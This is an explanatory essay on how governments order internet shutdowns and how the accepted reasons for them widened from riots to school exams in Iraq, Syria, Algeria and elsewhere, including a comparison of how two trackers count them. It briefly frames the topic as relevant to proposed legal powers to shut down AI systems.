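# How the accepted reasons for internet shutdowns widened from riots to school exams, and whether a law for shutting down AI systems could avoid the same

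## What an internet shutdown is and the emergencies that first justified it

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption that makes internet or mobile service unusable for a population or an area. Usually a government orders it and telecom companies carry it out. Some shutdowns last two hours and others last years, and they can cover a single town or a whole country. Access Now, a digital rights group that tracks shutdowns with partners around the world, lists 313 in 52 countries for 2025 in its report *When repression meets resistance* (2026).

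When governments first had to defend internet shutdowns, they cited riots and deaths. Several now shut down the internet for school exams. This change is also relevant to AI, because lawmakers have begun to draft powers to switch off AI systems, such as the US AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. The argument for those powers also starts from an emergency.

### From the order to the disconnection

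Companies run most networks under state licences, so a government that wants a shutdown generally sends them a suspension order, a written instruction to stop service. On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, the Uganda Communications Commission, the industry regulator, ordered every mobile operator and internet provider to suspend public access from 6 p.m. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the regulator cited online misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement. Dawan Africa (2026) reported that a committee of security agencies had recommended the shutdown, which had no set end date and was to last until the regulator issued a "restoration notice". The order also halted outbound data roaming and the sale of new SIM cards (African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, *Press Release on the Suspension of Public Internet Access*, 2026), presumably to close off ways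 around the shutdown.

Orders can be far less formal. Egypt went offline shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, in the first week of the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses they can reach through it, and routers around the world keep a table of these announcements, called routes. James Cowie of the monitoring firm Renesys reported in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011) that Egyptian providers withdrew about 3,500 routes. This left about 93 per cent of Egyptian networks unreachable from the rest of the world. The providers dropped out in sequence, which to Cowie looked like people "getting phone calls, one at a time". In an interview for Scientific American's *How Was Egypt's Internet Access Shut Off?*, he said that after each call a manager probably passed the message to the engineers, who logged in to the routers, changed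 one or two lines of configuration and were done thirty seconds later.

Ramadan (2018), in *Isolation.. The cutting of communication during the January 2011 revolution*, traced the decision behind the phone calls to a meeting of ministers on 20 January, five days before the first big demonstration. The ministers recommended a round-the-clock operations room that included the three mobile companies, and the interior minister, Habib al-Adly, later gave that room its instructions. For legal cover they relied on Article 67 of the 2003 telecommunications law, which lets the authorities take over any operator's network in a natural disaster, during a declared public mobilisation, or in "any other situations related to national security". A statutory trigger is the condition a law sets before an official may use a power. This one constrains officials very little, because its last phrase is broad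 enough to cover the other two situations.

Vodafone said that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue the order and that "we are obliged to comply with it" (Olivarez-Giles, *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service*, 2011). It later added that the state could have closed the network itself, and that service would then have taken much longer to restore (Converge Digest, *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt*, 2011). A few months later, a court cleared the companies on the ground that they risked losing their licences and facing criminal penalties if they disobeyed.

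Withdrawing routes is a crude method that anyone monitoring the routing table can see. Iran used it in part in 2019. By 2026, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026), the authorities left the routes in place and blocked the traffic underneath them, so an observer who checked only the routing table could have missed the shutdown. Other methods bypass the network entirely. One is to cut the electricity, which is also easier to deny. Björksten (2022), in *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns*, recounts that Syrian authorities often did this where a street protest was due in the early months of the Arab Spring.

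### How much gets cut

A full cut stops both fixed and mobile internet, as in Egypt, while a mobile-only cut leaves fixed broadband running. The authorities made a mobile-only cut to stop rumours after a clash in the central jail at Srinagar, the main city of Indian-administered Kashmir, according to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that keeps a public log of shutdowns. Journalists could still file stories over fixed lines. But *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), points out that where only the well-off can afford broadband, a mobile cut is a complete blackout for most people.

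Throttling means slowing the connection without severing it. In February 2019, after a deadly attack on security forces in Kashmir's Pulwama district, officials cut mobile data in the south of the valley and slowed it to 2G in Srinagar. 2G is a 1990s standard that may carry text but hardly any video. A platform block cuts off particular apps or sites while the rest of the internet works. UN Geneva's *UN warns of rising internet shutdowns as digital blackouts spread worldwide* (2026) describes one such block, Nepal's suspension of 26 social media and messaging services in September 2025.

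Whether a platform block counts as a shutdown is partly a matter of convention. OHCHR includes blocks on services that people use to communicate with one another. Björksten uses the same criterion, and so classes blocking WhatsApp as a shutdown but blocking Wikipedia as censorship. A published total can therefore include both a ban on one messaging app and a national blackout.

The two also differ in how long they last. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that 70.8 per cent of all recorded incidents ended within a day, but platform blocks that were still active had already run for a median of more than 900 days. Carnegie Endowment (2022) had noticed the same trend and asked whether a "shutdown" with no end date is still a shutdown or the permanent state of the network.

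### The early cases: Urumqi, Kashmir, Cairo

On 5 July 2009 a riot broke out in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang in western China, between members of the Uyghur minority and Han Chinese. The official death toll soon reached at least 156, CIO Australia reported. Beijing Review (2009) reported 1,103 people injured and 260 vehicles and 203 shops wrecked. The city's Communist Party chief, Li Zhi, openly acknowledged that officials had cut internet connections in some areas to "quench the riot quickly and prevent violence from spreading to other places" (China Daily, *Internet cut in Xinjiang to 'prevent spread of riot'*, 2009).

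It is hard to think of a better reason for a shutdown, but this one soon went beyond what that reason could justify. Global Voices' *China* (2010) summarises a Chinese internet user's account of a region with no text messages or overseas calls, and no internet except sites hosted in Xinjiang and some government pages. The authorities announced full restoration in May 2010, ten months after the riot, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Internet Available in Xinjiang, But Controls Over Information Remain* (2010).

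Mobile internet in Kashmir stopped on 9 February 2013, the morning India hanged Afzal Guru, a Kashmiri convicted over an attack on the national parliament. The authorities gave no reason that day, the Deccan Herald reported. A senior telecom official later told Nandakumar (2013, *Anonymous joins protests against Internet shutdown in Kashmir*) that the aim was to avoid a further escalation of violence. Clashes had by then killed three people and injured more than 50. An industry executive told Nandakumar that Home Ministry officials had simply asked providers to switch off, and that the companies had heard nothing since.

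Less than a month later, the authorities cut mobile internet in Kashmir again, this time for a weaker reason. A Kashmiri student had died in Hyderabad, and separatist groups had called for a march. Business Standard's *Mobile internet services in Kashmir snapped* (2013) quoted official sources as saying that the internet "could be used for mobilising people". Mobilising people may lead to violence, but it is not itself violence. The Deccan Herald also reported that officials suspended service every Republic Day and Independence Day as a precaution.

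Officials cited violence when they had to defend a large shutdown in public, but it is not quite right that governments began with true emergencies and only later got careless. Egypt is another case that fits that history poorly. Ramadan found that the government had rehearsed its 2011 shutdown twice, first during a strike in April 2008 and again in October 2010, when the communications minister told mobile companies to block text messages from abroad after one had spread a false rumour that Mubarak was dead.

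### Pretext, and widening without a lie

A stated reason is the justification a government gives for a shutdown, true or not. The occasion is the event that the shutdown coincides with. In Uganda the occasion was an election, and the stated reasons were misinformation, fraud and incitement. Shutdown databases tend to label the occasion the "trigger", which is easy to confuse with the statutory trigger. Sometimes there is an occasion but no stated reason. Using civil society records for 2016 to 2021, OHCHR found no known official justification for 228 of 931 shutdowns.

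A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. In May 2011, after Mubarak's fall, an Egyptian administrative court found that national security had been a pretext for the blackout. The judges called it the "apparent cause", and Masaar's *Fining the president, prime minister, and minister of interior* quotes their conclusion that the aim was "protecting the regime and its head". They fined Mubarak, former interior minister Adly and former prime minister Nazif a total of 540 million Egyptian pounds. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the ruling in 2018. Egypt Independent's *Supreme Court clears Mubarak, Adly, Nazif over communications blackout during 2011 revolt* reports that the court relied on witnesses who spoke of "hidden hands" and foreign sabotage, and held that the cut had served the public interest. The first ruling is more persuasive, because ministers planned for a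 cut before anyone had marched. Still, the courts' opposite findings about motive suggest that pretext is hard to prove.

Widening, also called mission creep, happens when people gradually come to accept reasons for using a power that are further and further from the danger that first justified it, and it doesn't require anyone to lie.

In 2016 questions from Algeria's national school-leaving exam leaked, and more than half a million candidates had to sit papers again. The authorities blocked social media during the resit, and the education minister spoke of "fairness and equality of opportunity", according to Fortune (2016). Two years later the government cut the whole internet during exams. The operator Algérie Télécom said that it was following government instructions "aimed at ensuring the high school diploma tests run smoothly", as MercoPress (2018) reported. The stated motive is enough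 to explain these shutdowns, since a minister who has just rerun an exam for half a million teenagers would naturally want to stop the next leak. The usual remedy for pretext is to expose the real reason, but that does nothing here because the government has already announced it.

### A yardstick for comparing reasons

If sincerity does not separate a good reason from a bad one, something else has to. Four questions do most of the work.

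The first two questions are how grave and how imminent the feared harm is. The third is how much the harm depends on the internet, since a shutdown can prevent only what needs a connection. Russia's many recent mobile internet cuts look weak on this point. Officials broadly justify them as a defence against drones, but Access Now notes that drones do not strictly need mobile internet and that many of the cuts happened in places with no drone attacks. The last question is how many uninvolved people lose service, and for how long.

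These questions overlap with the human rights tests of necessity and proportionality, but they are only for comparing reasons, and a high score does not justify a shutdown. OHCHR holds that blanket shutdowns are never justified and that targeted ones may be justified only in the most exceptional circumstances, as a last resort.

| | Riot (Urumqi, 2009) | School exam (Algeria, 2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
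| Gravity | Very high: at least 156 dead | Low: unfair marks, perhaps a resit |
| Imminence | High at first, then fading over ten months | High: the exam has a fixed date, and questions had leaked before |
| Dependence on the internet | Disputed | Strong for leaked papers, weaker for other cheating |
| Uninvolved people | Most of a region, for months | Most of the country's internet users, for hours at a time |

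The third row needs some justification. Li said that exiled Uyghur leader Rebiya Kadeer had used the internet "and other means of communication" to organise the riot, but the evidence police described consisted of recorded phone calls. Crowds can also gather without a connection. Egypt's crowds grew during the blackout, and OHCHR observes that spikes in violence followed many of the shutdowns that governments had justified on safety or security grounds. In Algeria, the 2016 exam questions did spread on social media. But even there, an internet shutdown doesn't block every way of cheating, because cheats can use ordinary phone calls and hidden earpieces, as Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre point out.

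Algeria's exam shutdown cut off many people who had nothing to do with cheating. TRT World's *Algeria blocks internet over five days to stop exam cheats* (2018) reported that nearly 27 million people were cut off, while Scroll.in's *Algeria blocks internet in an attempt to prevent cheating* gave the number of candidates as 700,000. That is close to 40 people offline for every candidate, and most candidates were presumably not cheating. The Urumqi shutdown also overwhelmingly affected people who had not rioted, and it lasted far longer than Algeria's.

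The riot and the exam, then, differ clearly in how serious the harm is. The harm feared in the exam case is just as imminent and may depend more on the internet. A law that allowed shutdowns whenever a harm was imminent and would spread over the internet would cover the exam at least as easily as the riot.

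## What the counts show about why governments cut the internet

Two organisations publish worldwide counts of internet shutdowns sorted by occasion. For 2025, Access Now lists 11 exam shutdowns and the Internet Society lists 59. Both figures are defensible because the two groups count different things, but the gap matters a good deal when judging whether the reasons for shutdowns have widened.

### What each organisation counts

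Access Now's tracker goes back to 2016. Its staff work from news reports, government orders, traffic measurements and accounts from local partners, and they leave out shutdowns shorter than an hour. For each shutdown, they record in separate columns the occasion, the government's stated reason and whether the government acknowledged the shutdown. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) attributes 125 of the 313 shutdowns in 2025 to conflict, 64 to protests and political instability, 12 to elections and 11 to exams. Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns.

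The Internet Society's log of shutdowns, Pulse, starts in 2019. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports that it held 916 events in 61 countries by the end of 2025. Each event has one "cause or trigger", which the *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* defines as the primary motivation. Staff mark an event as over once traffic has returned to at least 80 per cent of its earlier level.

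| | Access Now | Internet Society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year covered | 2016 | 2019 |
| What makes one entry | One decision, however many cuts follow from it | One interruption of service |
| Platform blocks | Any platform for two-way communication | Only a country's ten most popular web services, and only if the block is nationwide |
| Exam shutdowns, 2024 | 16 | 85 |
| Exam shutdowns, 2025 | 11 | 59 |

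### Iraq in 2025: six shutdowns or 52

Iraq accounts for most of the difference. Rosson and Anthonio list six exam shutdowns there in 2025, one for each exam period. During those periods, between May and September, the authorities cut the internet nationwide 36 times and in the Kurdistan region alone another 16 times. Access Now reasons that officials made roughly one deliberate choice before each period began, and that the separate cuts only carried it out. The Internet Society counts a cut on Monday and another on Tuesday as two events if service recovers in between.

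Replacing Iraq's six entries with the 52 separate cuts raises Access Now's count from 11 to 57. This is close to 59 partly by luck, because the other five entries include a run of cuts in Syria that would also add to the total if counted separately, and Access Now's exam list for 2025 omits India, one of the four countries where the Internet Society finds exam shutdowns most prominent. Still, the counting rule alone can produce a gap this large. The figures for 2023 differ in the same way. Internet Society (2024) had 24 exam shutdowns in Iraq, while Access Now's *Shrinking Democracy, Growing Violence* had six Iraqi shutdowns of every kind.

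The effect on percentages is even bigger. For 2024, *Sharing Access Now's 2024 #KeepItOn internet shutdown report*, a mailing-list announcement, gives 16 exam shutdowns out of 296, or about 5 per cent. The share was about 62 per cent in the Internet Society's figures from before its recent audit, which had 133 incidents in total. *Iraq and Syria Account for 85 Percent of Exam-Related Internet Shutdowns*, also from the Internet Society, gives the number of exam shutdowns as 83. Depending on the source used, a journalist could truthfully report exams as a minor reason for shutdowns or as the main one.

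Access Now's *Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project (STOP)* (2023), the tracker's codebook, tells compilers to record repeated cuts in India one by one, because each may rest on its own order, but to group the exam cuts in Iraq and Syria, which often follow from a single order. Because this method counts decisions, a government that orders a whole season of shutdowns in advance adds only one to the count, even if it cuts service as often as a government that issues a new order each time. The count can therefore fall as shutdowns become more routine, while people lose service just as often. This is a flaw for a study of how the accepted reasons widened, because such a study needs to detect shutdowns becoming routine.

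Counting interruptions has the opposite fault. In the Internet Society's log, the wartime shutdown of about 819 days in Ethiopia's Tigray region is one event, while an Iraqi exam season of a few weeks can produce a dozen or more. Neither method accounts for how long a shutdown lasted or how many people it affected. Access Now's 2019 total includes both Chad's 472-day block on social media and a Wi-Fi cut on the London Underground by British authorities to deter climate protesters.

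Comparing the exam and conflict figures within either dataset is therefore a poor way to judge which reason is more common. It is safer to track how each figure changes over time.

### Old reasons stayed and new ones joined them

Conflict is the most common reason for shutdowns in Access Now's data. Rosson, Anthonio and Tackett's *Shrinking Democracy, Growing Violence* counted at least 74 conflict shutdowns in 2023, and the number rose to 103 in 2024 and 125 in 2025. Protest shutdowns were about as common in 2025, at 64, as in 2019, when Taye's *Targeted, Cut Off, and Left in the Dark* recorded at least 65, though the 2025 category also includes political instability.

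Exam shutdowns show no upward trend in Access Now's figures. According to the Internet Health Report, preventing exam cheating accounted for nearly 7 per cent of shutdowns in 2017. In 2025 the share was 3.5 per cent. Some of that decline may come from better coverage of wars and platform blocks, which raises the total.

Governments probably added exams to their older reasons for shutdowns rather than replacing them. In the Internet Society's data, exam shutdowns rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024 before falling to 59 in 2025, while protest shutdowns fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024. But Access Now's count of protest shutdowns stayed flat, which casts doubt on the idea that exams replaced protests. In July 2025, for example, Sudan cut mobile internet nationwide for part of the exam period, during a civil war that had already brought other shutdowns. The practice also extends beyond the Middle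 East and North Africa, as Kenya blocked Telegram during national exams for the third year running.

Access Now's conflict figure includes shutdowns that armies and armed groups cause, sometimes in another country, by bombing telecom equipment, jamming signals or launching cyberattacks. In such cases there may be no suspension order and no official justifying the shutdown to the public. Of the 125 conflict shutdowns in 2025, 93 were in the Asia-Pacific region, and Myanmar alone had 95 shutdowns of all kinds. The increase may reflect the course of a few wars more than any change in what governments consider a good reason for a shutdown.

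The known gaps in the data mostly concern war and security. Access Now has catalogued 17 shutdowns imposed by Russian authorities inside Russia in 2025, but emerging information suggests there were hundreds or even thousands, supposedly to stop drones. Myanmar's army has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody documented. A complete count would therefore widen the lead of security reasons over exams, at least by Access Now's method.

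Both datasets start years after the shutdowns in Urumqi and Cairo, too late to capture the move from riots to exams. Access Now's *Fighting Internet Shutdowns Around the World* (2018) reported that school exams were already the third most common reason governments gave by the middle of 2018, when Access Now had been collecting data for only two and a half years. The counts can show how often governments have used the exam reason since then, but not how it first became accepted.

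### Whether better labelling explains the rise

A sceptic could say that the Internet Society's exam figures rose because its staff got better at labelling. The largest class in the log, with 389 of the 916 events (about 42 per cent), is "government action", which covers shutdowns that were clearly intentional but that the compilers could not confidently link to anything more specific. This class fell by 97 events, from 119 in 2019 to 22 in 2025, while exam shutdowns rose by 42. The fall is large enough that better labelling could account for the whole rise in exam shutdowns.

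The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, which audited the log together, think the fall in "government action" probably reflects changes in why governments order shutdowns and in how they disclose or justify them. They also say it may partly result from the difficulty of identifying the cause of older shutdowns years later. Most early entries rely on local reports without official or technical confirmation, one monitoring service has closed, and public measurements from another, IODA, are no longer available for the years before 2022. If a school board asked for a shutdown in 2019 and no copy of the order survives, an auditor in 2025 might well have left the event under "government action".

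This objection is partly right, but it probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Exam shutdowns are among the easiest to identify afterwards, because exam timetables are public and the cuts usually follow them. A more likely source of many of the unlabelled events of 2019 is local shutdowns during army operations in Kashmir, which a compiler might know to be deliberate without knowing much else. Taye counts 121 shutdowns in India that year, and she lists military action, mostly in India, as the second most common cause worldwide after protests. But this is an inference from another organisation's data, and only a fresh review of the 2019 records could test it. Even that might not settle the matter, because the early IODA data is gone.

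The totals also change over time because Access Now keeps adding shutdowns it learns about late. Its figure for 2019 rose from 213 to 221, for 2023 from 283 to 289, and for 2024 from 296 to 304. The record of 313 in 2025 is nine higher than the revised 2024 total, which is about the size of one of these revisions. A difference that small between neighbouring years is almost no evidence of a real change. The Internet Society also revised its exam figure for 2024, from 83 to 85, but that change is too small to matter here.

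The global counts are decent evidence that exam shutdowns became more frequent after 2019, though it is uncertain how steeply they rose. They are good evidence that exam shutdowns have become an established practice in several countries. Even if labelling explained the whole increase, there were still 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, and governments regularly use a reason that played no part in the early defences of the shutdowns in Urumqi or Cairo.

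### What governments admit, and the limits on reading motive

Governments publicly acknowledged only 33 per cent of protest shutdowns in 2025, according to Rosson and Anthonio, who exclude India because officials there are legally required to publish their orders. When governments did acknowledge a shutdown, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. Schneier (2025), in *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, describes a group of large shutdowns from late 2025, including national ones in Tanzania and Cameroon. The authorities officially acknowledged or justified only one of them.

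Taye gives a more detailed breakdown for 2019, when governments acknowledged 116 of the 213 shutdowns. The official reason was fighting fake news, hate speech or content that promoted violence in 33 cases, precaution in 30, public safety in 24, national security in 14 and school exams in only three. Protests were the most common occasion for shutdowns that year, but Taye's list of official reasons does not include protest.

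Access Now's current categories, which list the occasions for shutdowns and the reasons governments state, follow the same pattern. Protests, elections and visits by officials are listed only as occasions, while "public safety" and "national security" are listed only as stated reasons. Apart from "unknown" and "other", exams are the only item on both lists. A minister can openly give exams as the reason for a shutdown, but has to give a different reason when the aim is to stop a demonstration.

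This affects any ranking of stated reasons, because it covers only shutdowns that governments were willing to explain. Exams ranked third among stated reasons in Access Now's data up to mid-2018, but they are not on its list of the seven most common suspected causes for the same period. Governments are probably more willing to announce exam shutdowns than most others, which would make exams a larger share of explanations than of shutdowns.

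A government's stated reason for a shutdown can differ from the occasion without being a lie. Access Now labels the occasion "actual_cause", which slightly encourages readers to assume a lie, but its compilers are judging the cause from timing, local reports and whatever documents they can find. A government that cites public safety during a protest in which people are dying may be protecting itself, the public, or both. Reasons can also change during a shutdown. Iran's national shutdown of January 2026 began during protests and later appeared to have more to do with US and Israeli airstrikes, but the Internet Society's method allows only one primary motivation. One stated reason can also cover many occasions. Dawn's *India tops world with most internet shutdowns* reported that in 2018 authorities who cited fake news, rumours or hate speech were often responding to protests, elections, communal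 violence or militant activity.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an outage was deliberate. When service failed in Kenya during protests in 2024, internet providers blamed undersea cables and the government denied planning any restrictions. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre call it a likely shutdown. Counting such cases can't prove what officials intended, and even the Egyptian courts disagreed about what Mubarak intended.

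Repeated shutdowns are better evidence of why a government cuts the internet. If it does so on exam days, restores access afterwards and does the same the next year, the exams are very probably the reason, even if the government also benefits in other ways. A single shutdown on the day of a protest is much weaker evidence that the protest was the reason.

Both organisations also campaign against shutdowns, and they run a joint campaign against exam shutdowns with SMEX, another digital rights group. That gives them a reason to look hard for such cases, though it would not explain why Access Now's exam count is so low. A more basic limit is that the counts can't show whether the range of accepted reasons widened, because the trackers record what governments did and what they said about it, but not whether a judge, a telecom company or the public found the reason good enough.

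## How exam shutdowns became a yearly routine in Iraq, Syria and Algeria

Governments usually announce exam shutdowns and their hours in advance, so a shutdown is fairly easy to follow from start to finish. Iraq's 2026 middle school finals, for example, began on 20 May, with more than 900,000 students due to sit them at more than 7,000 centres, according to 964media's *90-minute internet shutdown approved for exams as new minister proposes alternatives*.

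### One exam morning in Iraq

Iraqi students in the same year take the same exam on the same day, and schools usually receive the papers only a few hours beforehand, as The Jakarta Post's *Iraq shuts down internet to prevent exam cheating* (2016) explained. One photo from anyone who handles the papers on the way could spoil the exam for the whole country. Kurdistan 24's *Iraq’s communication ministry refuses to enforce internet blackout for final exams* mentions an NBC report on Facebook groups that shared exam questions for as little as $9.

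Iraq's education ministry normally asks the communications ministry for a shutdown, and in recent years the cabinet has made the decision. On 19 May 2026 the cabinet approved a cut from 6:00 to 7:30 a.m. on exam days, and Communications Minister Mustafa Sanad announced it in a video. The internet went off the next morning, while the exam papers were on their way to the schools. Internet Society (2026) recorded the fall in traffic using measurements from the network company Cloudflare and the monitoring project IODA. The cut did not apply to the Kurdistan Region in the north, which has its own government.

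Service was due back at 7:30, apparently before the candidates started writing, so the Iraqi cut is a way to protect papers in transit and does not stop candidates from using phones in the exam hall. Normal speeds may take longer to return. Ammar Daoud Al-Ithawi, a communications specialist at Al-Nahrain University, told SMEX (2024) that servers that keep local copies of popular content need about 11 hours to recover from a morning cut.

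A single announcement can cover weeks of such mornings. The May timetable had eight exams, the last on 14 June, and vocational schools had another eight between 13 June and 4 July. The second round of middle school exams had 15 between 26 August and 12 September, and the government shortened the cut for these to 50 minutes, from 6:20 to 7:10 (Internet Society, 2026).

The Kurdistan Region had its own exam shutdown that summer, for one hour on each of five mornings. *Internet Services to Be Suspended During Grade 12 Examination Days* (Salar, 2026) lists exemptions for banks, cash machines, international airports and smart electricity meters, among others. Engineers can evidently keep particular users online during a shutdown when asked.

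### Iraq: from ISIS to the sixth grade

Iraq first shut down the internet in June 2014, after the militant group ISIS had taken control of several provinces. SMEX reports that the government cited what it called an exceptional security situation. The shutdown covered nearly a quarter of the country, according to Benton's *Iraqi government shut down the Internet to...prevent exam cheating?*. A year later, on 27 June 2015, the government cut off the whole country for three hours, apparently to stop people sharing answers to a junior high school entrance exam taken by children of about 12.

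The exam mattered to families because pupils who score too low in the sixth grade lose their place in public education, as Doug Madory, an analyst at the monitoring firm Dyn, explained in Global Voices' *Why Are We Still Doing This?* (2017). In May 2016 the Iraqi government shut down the national fibre-optic backbone ten times, for three hours each, and it did so again for make-up exams in August and October. Education ministry spokeswoman Hadeel al-Ameri said openly that the ministry had asked for the cuts because some students, "those who are lazy", had started looking for answers online.

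Iraq may have paused its exam shutdowns during the pandemic. In *Internet Shutdowns to Prevent Cheating During Exams*, a 2022 study for SMEX, Cupler writes that Iraq last cut the internet for exams in 2019. But The Record's *It's exam time in Syria — and that means internet shutdowns* (2022) cites an Access Now report that lists Iraq among the countries that did so in 2021.

In 2023 Iraq's communications minister, Hayam Al-Yasiri, turned down the education ministry's request to cut the internet during exams, and for a few weeks the practice seemed to have ended. The education ministry then took the matter to the cabinet, which sided with it, according to Kreitem's *Iraq to Shutdown Internet During 2025 Exam Period* (2025). Cuts followed from June to September. When announcing the last round, the communications ministry's spokesman said the ministry "does not support the interruption of internet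 services" and hoped the education ministry would find another solution, according to Shafaq News' *Temporary internet service interruption in Iraq following cabinet directive* (2023). By May 2025 Iraq had cut the internet for exams more than 100 times since the cabinet's decision, by Kreitem's count.

Primary school exams went ahead in May 2024 without an internet shutdown, for the first time since 2015. Education ministry spokesman Kareem Alsayed told SMEX that these were the first exams to take place in good security conditions, and that the country's "frail security situation" had been the reason for the earlier shutdowns. Poor security doesn't obviously explain a measure against cheating, though Alsayed may have meant that the police had been unable to guard the exam papers. Either way, he was defending exam shutdowns with the reason the government had given in 2014. A week after the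 primary exams began, the communications ministry announced two-hour shutdowns for the middle school exams.

### Algeria: longer cuts, then platform blocks

Algeria's exam shutdowns began with a serious leak of exam papers in June 2016. Officials said they blocked social media during the resit to keep the exam fair and to protect students from fake exam papers, according to Africanews' *Algeria temporarily blocks social media to fight exam cheating* (2016). Police had by then arrested dozens of people over the leaks.

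Global Voices reverses the order of these events, saying that the government disabled mobile internet first, the papers leaked anyway, and the ministry had to arrange resits. That would make Algeria an example of a failed shutdown. Africanews, reporting on the day of the resit, put the leak before the block, and its account is more reliable on this point because it was written at the time. The 2016 leak is therefore a reason Algeria began to cut service, and it doesn't show that shutdowns fail to prevent leaks.

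Exam papers leaked again in 2017. For 2018, Education Minister Nouria Benghabrit announced nationwide internet cuts during the first hour of each exam and phone jammers at every centre, as Techawkng's *Algeria to block internet access to prevent cheating during exams* (2018) reported. The ministry had already tried cameras and metal detectors, but argued that leaks spread online too quickly for these to be enough.

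Two years later, the shutdowns had grown from the first hour to most of the day. In September 2020, the Algerian authorities cut the internet from 7:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. for five days without warning, according to Cupler. That year, President Abdelmadjid Tebboune publicly criticised exam shutdowns, saying they were bad for a country that wanted a digital economy. In June 2021, the authorities cut the internet again in the morning and afternoon, and slowed it down in between.

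Since then Algeria has moved towards blocking platforms, as it had also done in 2019, when NetBlocks' *Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, WhatsApp and other social media blocked in Algeria* (2019) listed more than a dozen blocked services. In 2023 the country's routes stayed up during the exams while providers blocked particular sites, according to Internet Society's *Algeria begins shutting down the internet during exams*. People could still lose a day's work. Ahmed, a freelance designer, told The New Arab that he had got nothing done and had written a long email to explain the situation to his American boss. Internet Society (2024) reported a similar pattern in 2024. By 2025 the blocks covered specific messaging apps during exam hours, and many people noticed little or nothing, according to Access Now (2025).

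### Syria: a practice that outlived Assad

Sources disagree about when Syria's exam shutdowns began. Cupler and SMEX (2023) give 2015, while Madory, who measured the early cuts, gives 2016. Cupler cites a SMEX post by Ali Sibai for the 2015 date, but Sibai writes in *Another Internet Blackout In Syria During Exams* that the government has cut the internet during exams every year since 2016.

The evidence for 2016 is much stronger than the evidence for 2015. Vice matched nine national outages between 31 July and 11 August 2016 with nine exams, including physics and chemistry. These were make-up exams, and Madory had also seen outages during the first round in June. There may have been a shutdown in 2015, but 2016 is the first year for which measurements show one.

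Syria cut the internet from about 4 to 8 a.m., while exam papers were being distributed around the country, and kept mobile service off until 11, while candidates were writing. So the Syrian shutdown, unlike the Iraqi one, was also meant to stop cheating in the exam hall. In earlier years, questions had appeared on social media 30 to 60 minutes before each exam, according to CircleID's *Syria Shuts Down Internet to Prevent Cheating During National High School Exams* (2016).

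In June 2021 Syria's education minister, Darem Tabbaa, promised to end the shutdowns from the following school year. The ministry had begun encrypting exam questions for delivery and testing surveillance cameras. But in May and June 2022 the state telecom company scheduled four more cuts of three and a half hours each, The Record reported. For the August exams it added a new reason, "cyber intrusions and attacks" on the exams, according to SMEX. In 2024 the authorities also cut phone calls for an hour and a half on exam mornings. A woman named Reham, who fell ill alone at home, told SMEX (2024) that she could not call an ambulance or a friend.

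After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government kept the exam shutdowns but reduced them. In a joint statement, the education and communications ministries said they would cut only mobile service, for as short a time and in as small an area as possible. They said they had studied alternatives but could not have any ready in time, and they promised customers compensation. The timetable had 11 cuts between 21 June and 3 August 2025, totalling about 15 hours. Internet Society (2025) noted that traffic still fell considerably across the whole country on 24 June. The cut was probably less local than the ministries had suggested, and many Syrians probably depend on mobile internet.

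In 2026 Syria seems to have stopped shutting down the internet for exams. When the exams began in June, the Syrian Future Movement's *The start of the 2026 high school exams* (2026) praised the communications ministry for deciding not to interrupt service and for giving the education ministry other technology to prevent cheating. This statement from a political group is weaker evidence than traffic measurements would be. If it is accurate, 2026 was Syria's first exam season in ten years without a shutdown.

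### Uzbekistan came first

Uzbekistan shut down mobile services for exams before Syria and Iraq did. On a university entrance exam day in August 2011, five mobile operators there suspended mobile internet, texts and picture messages for four hours. AFP's *Uzbekistan 'halts mobile Internet, SMS' for exam day* (2011) reports that the cut affected some 19 million phone users and that local journalists said it happened every year. Some exam shutdowns are therefore at least as old as the one in Cairo, and not every government used shutdowns against riots before using them for exams.

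But the Uzbek operators hid what they were doing by blaming "urgent maintenance work", and they used the same phrase three years later, as RFE/RL's *Uzbekistan Blocks Mobile Internet, SMS During Exams* reported. In Iraq, by contrast, the education ministry's spokeswoman explained the exam shutdown to foreign reporters within a year of the first one. Around 2015, governments began to give exams as a reason in public.

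Other countries followed. Jordan began blocking messaging apps on exam days in 2015. Mauritania began exam shutdowns a year after Algeria, according to APC, a network of digital rights groups, and last cut service for exams in 2019. Sudan started in 2020. Kenya began blocking Telegram in 2023, when police arrested six administrators of channels, some with more than 18,000 members, that were sharing exam material, according to NetBlocks (2023).

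Sudan's shutdowns suggest that exams can also serve as a pretext. The mobile internet cuts there in July 2025 came at exam times and lasted about three hours on each of four days, but they began only midway through the exam period, and the government never acknowledged them. Access Now reports that some people suspected a wider attempt to control information during the civil war.

### On whose authority

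Officials who announce these shutdowns seldom mention a law. In June 2024 the Iraqi communications ministry cited "higher directives" and the education ministry's request, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq to cut internet service during sixth preparatory grade exams* (2024). Article 40 of Iraq's constitution guarantees freedom of communication, and Article 46 allows restrictions only by law. Dhuha Refaat Allami, an Iraqi lawyer, told SMEX that the exam shutdowns blatantly infringe these rights. Allami said companies could sue the two ministries, as another lawyer had done over the 2019 protest shutdown.

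Syria's telecom company also cited a request from the education ministry. The state controls the gateways that connect private providers to the global internet, so it hardly needs their consent. In Algeria the telecommunications and education ministers made the decision together, and private providers' operating contracts require them to obey the telecommunications minister, Cupler writes.

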